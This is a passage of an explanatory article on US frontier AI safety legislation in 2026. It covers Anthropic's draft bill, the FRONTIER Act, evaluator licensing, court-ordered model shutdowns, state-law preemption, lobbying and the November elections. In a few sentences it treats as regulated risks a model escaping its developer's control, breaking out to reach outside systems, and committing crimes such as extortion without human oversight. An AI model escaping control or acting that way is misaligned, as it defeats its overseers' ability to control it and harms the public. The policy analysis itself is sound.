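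Other critics, including Mother Jones, attacked the threshold, under which the government could not block a model that seemed likely to kill only a few people. But Anthropic took its figures for deaths and damage from Californian law, and the FRONTIER Act uses the same ones. The draft covers only harm caused by biological weapons, cyberattacks or a model's escape from its developer's control. The FRONTIER Act also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, and crimes such as extortion that a model commits without meaningful human oversight.

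The attack on Hugging Face caused far less than $1 billion in damage, but Commerce might still be able to act because the threshold concerns what a model might do next. Officials could argue that a small break-in revealed a much larger danger, though they would have to convince a judge that the danger was imminent.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" and gave Anthropic credit for writing a bill at all. But he thought it was weaker than the FRONTIER Act in important ways, and was surprised that evaluators would not need a government licence. Developers could pay evaluators directly, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result, and could still shop around for lenient ones.

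Anthropic had described this danger itself. In June it suggested that the government might license evaluators, rate them and randomly assign the best ones to developers. It had also offered lawmakers several ways to stop a model, some of which let an agency act without first going to court. The draft adopts the more cautious of Anthropic's options.

Anthropic has reason to distrust the officials who would hold these powers. The Trump administration banned it from Pentagon contracts in February 2026 and forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*. Bullock accepted that someone who cared about safety might weaken a shutdown power to prevent a president from abusing it. That concern could explain why the draft requires a judge's approval, but not why it would override state laws.

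Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied on 18 October. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, a second post by thezvi, quotes his statement at length. Cimino wanted courts to act quickly in an emergency and agreed that the standard of proof must not be so high that nobody ever uses the power. He promised to reconsider the threshold and to look for ways to stop developers from shopping around for evaluators. He also pointed out that a judge could halt a company's internal use of a model as well as its release, and that developers would have to report any model that broke out and reached outside systems.

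Cimino conceded that the wording on state laws was not precise enough and said Anthropic would revise it, according to iXBT's *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики* (2026). The company had not published a new version by 22 October.

thezvi was unconvinced by Cimino's comparison with workplace safety, where courts can also issue emergency orders. Some AI accidents may be impossible to reverse, so he wanted the government to stop a model first and argue about it afterwards. The FRONTIER Act's provisional orders come closer to that. The greater the chance of irreversible harm, the more a few days' delay in court could cost, while the greater the chance of political abuse, the more valuable a judge becomes.

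### Whether the rules would exceed current practice

The companies already do much of what they ask governments to require. OpenAI had already begun monitoring its own training and testing more widely when it asked California to require this of everyone. Anthropic publishes regular risk reports and lets outside reviewers criticise them, and its framework would require all large developers to do the same.

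A law that only copies existing practice can still be useful because it makes the practice harder to drop. In an announcement about its compliance with SB 53, Anthropic argued that the law would prevent developers from quietly abandoning their transparency commitments once competition intensified. But in February 2026, Anthropic openly withdrew its promise to pause. SB 53 did not cover that promise, which was in the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary document that Anthropic had kept separate from the framework it used to comply with the law.

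Some requests would impose new requirements. OpenAI wants developers to notify an organisation promptly in writing if their models break through its security and reach protected systems or confidential information. Anthropic's framework would expose developers to fines that rise with their worldwide revenue. It also includes a power to block a model, which Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says went further than existing law or any proposal then before Congress. OpenAI also calls for limits at which developers must slow down or stop. This could be the most demanding request or could require nothing, depending on where governments set the limits.

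### Whether the rules would protect large developers from rivals

A law requiring monitoring like OpenAI's would cost OpenAI little extra, but a competitor without such monitoring would have to find the computing power, hire staff and write the software. Arco was in a similar position with its cleaner gasoline.

Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules could create a "moat" around established developers. OpenAI made much the same argument against state rules in 2025, writing that large firms could absorb compliance costs but young ones often could not. Kimura also accepted that the protections might be necessary.

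The concern arises from fixed costs. If evaluators, reports and compliance staff cost $20 million a year, they would take up 0.2 per cent of the budget of a developer that spends $10 billion a year, but 20 per cent of the budget of one that spends $100 million. The usual answer is to exempt smaller companies. Lehane would exclude startups and researchers who work far from the frontier, and both Anthropic's framework and the FRONTIER Act apply their heavier duties only to developers above a certain size.

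These exemptions protect small startups better than well-funded challengers. A new company might spend $400 million a year on AI for three years, or $1.2 billion in all, and earn $60 million in total over that time. If it trained a model above the FRONTIER Act's limit, it would count as a large developer under the Act and need a yearly audit. Anthropic's framework would exempt it because it would neither spend $1 billion nor earn $500 million in any one year.

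Anthropic's framework reaches further in another way, because its threshold for training compute is ten times lower. David Sacks, the former White House adviser, complained that the low threshold in Anthropic's draft could bring in much of Silicon Valley and hurt startups, iXBT reported. If the draft keeps the framework's financial thresholds, he is mostly wrong about startups, since a small company would be exempt however much computing power it used. The rules could still affect an older technology company that earns a lot from AI but trails the leading developers.

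A fixed limit may also become outdated. The FRONTIER Act lets officials raise its thresholds but not lower them, so smaller companies know that an agency cannot gradually extend the rules to them. But if training becomes more efficient, a developer could build a dangerous model below the limit, and only Congress could then bring it under the law. Anthropic suggests a threshold that eventually depends on what models can do, though officials would have to test a model to know whether the rules applied to it.

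### The dispute over state laws

The technology industry complains about state AI laws much as egg producers complain about state cage rules, and Republican leaders in Washington have tried several times to act on the industry's complaint. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). That December President Trump signed an order that set up a team of government lawyers to challenge state AI laws and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband money.

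In February 2026 the White House wrote to the leader of Utah's Senate to oppose a bill that would have required developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. The bill's author, Doug Fiefia, was a Republican, like the president. The bill had passed a committee in Utah's lower house without dissent but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). In March the White House asked Congress for a single national standard that would override state laws it considered unduly burdensome. Lennett (2026), in *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*, reports that the standard would have let states keep general laws to protect children and consumers.

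A presidential order can discourage a state from passing a law, but Alan Butler, director of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, argues that it cannot abolish one. Congress can do so within its constitutional powers.

In June 2026, Obernolte and Trahan proposed a three-year freeze on state regulation of AI model development, as part of a broader draft bill called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. States would still have been free to regulate how people used the models. In a letter, 203 state lawmakers opposed the freeze. Fiefia, who signed the letter, said that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

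The FRONTIER Act, which grew out of that draft, had no such time limit on its override of state law in Trahan's July summary. It would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reports, so the federal standard would have been a ceiling on these matters. States could still have protected children, applied their general laws and regulated businesses that use AI. The summary listed SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of the laws the clause targeted.

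Industry representatives argue that differing laws are expensive to follow. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, cites online safety laws that require companies to check users' ages but restrict the personal information they can collect to do so. Those requirements do conflict, but they are not part of the laws on frontier AI, which resemble one another. A developer can usually satisfy two similar reporting rules by following the stricter one. A disagreement about which model a state may shut down would be harder for a company to manage.

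OpenAI has moved furthest on this question. In 2025 it wanted federal agreements to count as compliance with state rules. By September 2026 it was encouraging states to adopt common safeguards that Congress could later make national, which it calls "reverse federalism". Lehane adds that common rules don't have to freeze the requirements, but he doesn't say whether states could go beyond a federal law's requirements. OpenAI could therefore support either a floor or a ceiling without contradicting him.

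Anthropic's position is clearer, but its draft bill conflicts with that position. In June the company said Congress should not override state laws without a federal law at least as strong as the company's own framework. Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in New York's legislature, noted that the October draft closely matched that framework and asked how it could still be sufficient after the summer's incidents. Other critics thought the draft was weaker than the framework and, in places, weaker than the state laws it would replace. The draft's lack of licences for evaluators only partly supports these critics, because the framework proposed exploring a licensing system but did not insist on one.

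Calvin also read the draft as barring states from suspending a model to protect their residents from imminent catastrophe. Cimino replied that Anthropic wanted states to keep an important role in regulating a developer's ability to shut down its models and in setting standards for evaluators. If the revised draft lets states do both, it will be closer to what Anthropic asked for in June.

### The change to the FRONTIER Act

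On 19 November 2026 Trahan announced that her bill would become a floor, leaving more protective state laws in force. If the federal law gave developers 15 days to report an incident, for example, a state could require a report within three days, but a state rule allowing 30 days would no longer apply.

Whole laws are harder to compare than deadlines. A state law might require stricter audits than the federal law but fewer public reports. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) asks who would decide whether such a law was more protective. A court could compare each duty separately, which would preserve the stricter audits, or compare the laws as a whole and strike down the entire state law. Trahan had published only a summary by 29 November, so the final wording may settle this.

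The change from a ceiling to a floor removes one benefit that companies expected from a federal law, because they would still have to follow stricter rules in some states. It also makes a modest federal law safer for the public. Supporters of regulation had reason to block any compromise that stopped states from setting stricter rules, but with a floor they can accept a weak federal rule and ask the states for more.

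### Other developers, trade groups and political money

The largest developers have pursued different strategies. Google, Meta and xAI signed the White House accord, which refers vaguely to future laws. xAI and the Justice Department had each sued earlier over Colorado's AI Act. In May, before a court had ruled on either suit, Colorado replaced the act with a version that Butler's group considered much weaker.

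*Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that two other technology trade groups, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, supported Obernolte and Trahan's June draft with its three-year freeze. CCIA has also campaigned against individual state bills. In May, it asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill, but he signed it.

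CCIA's chief economist estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue he expects from businesses adopting AI faster. The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on how much state laws slow adoption, which he had to assume. It also covers state AI laws of every kind, so it is a poor guide to the cost of a few laws on frontier developers.

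Companies have spent heavily to influence these rules, but lobbying totals rarely show what they wanted, because a total can include both requests for safety rules and ordinary commercial requests. Mother Jones reported that Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. The company also spent at least $90,000 in a year to promote data centres in California.

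Butler (2025) says in *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist* that the AI industry gave hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025 to political committees, which raise money to help or defeat candidates. He campaigns against the companies and gives no breakdown. According to a reporter quoted by thezvi, Meta put $65 million into the 2026 elections and later took back $25 million, leaving $40 million committed. thezvi calls this money "anti-regulation" and sees the refund as a sign that the industry's opponents were gaining strength.

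### What the November elections changed

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The new Congress meets in January. If the current Congress does not pass the FRONTIER Act before then, the bill will lapse and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

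The elections make a federal ceiling much less likely. The National Law Review expects state laws to keep setting the standard companies must meet, because most Democratic proposals treat federal rules as a floor. Developers that had hoped to exchange a federal safety law for relief from state rules now have less bargaining power.

But Democrats can't pass the FRONTIER Act on their own. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so at least four Republicans would have to support it. President Trump could then veto it, and Congress can override a veto only with two-thirds of each house. If every member voted and every Democrat was in favour, an override would need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

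Trahan's change could make those votes harder to get. Obernolte had not agreed to it by the end of November, and Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan might go ahead without him. Her version would also require more incident reports, as well as disclosures and audits when developers use AI to build new models with little human involvement. The president asked in his framework for a "minimally burdensome" national standard that overrode state laws, so he has more reason to veto this version than the one Obernolte introduced.

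A compromise is still possible. Congress could attach safety rules to a spending or defence bill that the president would find hard to reject. The election result might also soften Republican resistance, according to the National Law Review. Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, was working on a safety bill with two senior Republicans, Ted Cruz and John Thune. In September, some people interviewed for *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) thought it was the only safety bill with a chance of passing before 2027.

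The states do not have to wait for any of this. Democrats gained full control of six more state governments in November, and Fiefia, who won a seat in Utah's Senate, plans to reintroduce his bill.
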